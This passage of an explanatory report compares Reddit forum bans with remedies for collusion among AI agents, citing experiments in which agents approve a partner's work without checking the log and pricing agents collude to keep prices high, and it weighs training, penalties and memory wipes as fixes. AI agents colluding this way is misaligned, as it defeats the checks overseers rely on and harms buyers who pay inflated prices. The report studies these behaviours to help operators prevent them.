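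People changed less than the drop in hateful words suggests. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the earlier study included posts in the banned forums. Part of the drop therefore happened because those forums no longer existed. They excluded such posts when they studied a larger ban in June 2020, in which Reddit closed about 2,000 forums. Affected users posted 20% fewer slurs in the rest of Reddit, and the most active of them commented 10% more. The researchers found no sign that users had rebuilt the forums elsewhere on the site.

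The two bans were different, but 20% is probably the better guide to how much a ban changes the people who stay. An operator that cares only about total abuse on its own platform may find the larger figures more useful.

### Smaller and sometimes more extreme

A ban can also move the problem elsewhere. Many users of the forums that Reddit closed in 2015 regrouped on Voat, a rival site. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that the bans probably did not make the internet as a whole less hateful.

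*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. r/The_Donald supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who blamed their looks for their lack of relationships. After the moves, daily posts fell by 55% for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels, and both attracted fewer newcomers. Users on the new sites posted more on average, but mainly because the most active users were the ones who had moved.

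The Donald Trump community also became more extreme. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 42%. The other community showed no significant change. If the 42% increase applied to all posts, the Trump community would still have produced about a third fewer toxic posts, because it had shrunk so much. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a small, extreme group can do, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could not measure.

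Some groups move more than once. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) cites work on supporters of the QAnon conspiracy theory, who moved from Reddit to Voat and then to Poal.

### How far people are a guide to agents

People and agents both adjust their behavior to those around them. Reddit users adapted to forums with stricter norms, and two of Cahyono's three models broke the rule less often when their partner followed it. But the Reddit users had sought each other out, so closing the forums where they met took away something they valued. Cahyono's agents had no such attachment, and the ones that stayed behind kept breaking the rule with an unfamiliar partner.

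An operator can also wipe agents' memories or test a remedy on copies of them, which no platform can do with people. But people often notice when somebody else gets a penalty. Some Reddit moderators reportedly became more careful after the 2015 bans because they feared their forums would be next. An agent learns nothing from another agent's suspension unless somebody tells it or it can read about the case.

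The Reddit studies are probably a better guide to what principals will do. A seller whose agent loses access to one marketplace can move the agent, with its memory intact, to another. The first marketplace may then record a success while buyers elsewhere pay the higher prices. Partial enforcement can similarly remove the obvious offenders but leave better-hidden behaviour in place.

### Acting before collusion forms

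In the checking game, preventing the problem has worked better than intervening after it starts. Luo and colleagues trained a model before its agents began working together. In training, an agent that had the complete log gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. Without the log, it lost a point for accepting and got nothing for rejecting, so rejecting was the better choice however often the partner was right. If the training had instead rewarded correct verdicts and added an extra penalty for accepting faulty work, that penalty would have had to be more than 11 times the reward to make rejecting the better choice without the log.

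Training cut collusion from 65% of episodes to 1% and did not detectably worsen the agents' performance on their own tasks. Trained agents also mostly resisted colluding when paired with untrained ones, accepting without the log in 8.5% of their verdicts. Their untrained partners still did so in 69%, so training one agent protected the pair but did not correct the other agent's behavior. Luo and colleagues did not test whether training would work on agents that already had a history of colluding.

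Penalties also seem to work better when they apply from the start. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning programs faced a penalty, while still learning, for pricing above the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. In *Institutional AI*'s simulated markets, rules enforced throughout each run also greatly reduced collusion. These games differ too much from Cahyono's for a firm conclusion, but an agent that faces a penalty early does not have to unlearn a habit that has been rewarded.

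Waiting can therefore raise the intervention threshold by making a remedy less effective. In the earlier example, with $200,000 of harm at stake and a cost of $30,000 for a mistaken intervention, the threshold would be 13% if removing the incentive before collusion began always prevented the harm. In Cahyono's experiment, stopping the reward with a notice after collusion had formed reduced collusion by about a third for GPT-6-Luna and by 3% for Gemini. If the remedy prevented harm at those rates, the thresholds would be 31% and 83%. Real markets would give different figures, but delay can still make a worthwhile remedy pointless.

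The operator also has less evidence early on, and interrupting sound work can do harm, as it did when the accurate critic intervened in *The Intervention Paradox*. Early action is therefore easiest to justify when it doesn't single out a suspect. For example, an operator can fix an impossible rule before agents start work without disrupting any of them.

Research on Reddit supports the same conclusion. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that banning a forum earlier leaves fewer people to start a spin-off community, because the ban stops the forum from growing. Reddit can also quarantine a forum, which hides it from search results and shows visitors a warning. According to *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, quarantines greatly reduced recruitment but had little effect on existing members. Mild interventions may similarly keep new agents out of a collusive group without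 changing the behavior of the agents already in it.

### Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

An operator whose own rules or instructions caused the problem should correct them before punishing or replacing any agent. For example, replacing one of the three coding agents that fought over a program would have left their instructions just as contradictory.

If a reward that the operator controls is causing the problem, the operator should change the reward and wipe the agents' memories together. In Cahyono's experiment, neither step reliably ended collusion alone, but the combination ended it in every history. The operator should keep a copy of whatever it deletes so that it can restore useful information and a reviewer can check the decision.

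A market is harder to repair because sellers profit from high prices even when nothing has malfunctioned. The closest equivalent is to make price cuts more profitable, for example by steering buyers towards sellers that lower their prices. A new rival may help against simple learning programs, at least for a while. A marketplace usually cannot wipe the memory of a seller's agent, but it could ask the seller to do so before readmitting the agent. It would then have to watch the agent's prices, since it could not easily check whether the seller had complied.

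An operator that owns its agents can also use Cahyono's method to compare remedies before changing the live system. It can save the agents' history and resume copies of it in a simulation under different remedies. The trial has to last long enough for the problem to return. Starting fresh, the DeepSeek pairs that Cahyono selected took about three episodes on average to begin colluding, while the Gemini pairs took nearly seven. After a five-episode trial, an operator could therefore approve a remedy for Gemini agents that would fail a few episodes later.
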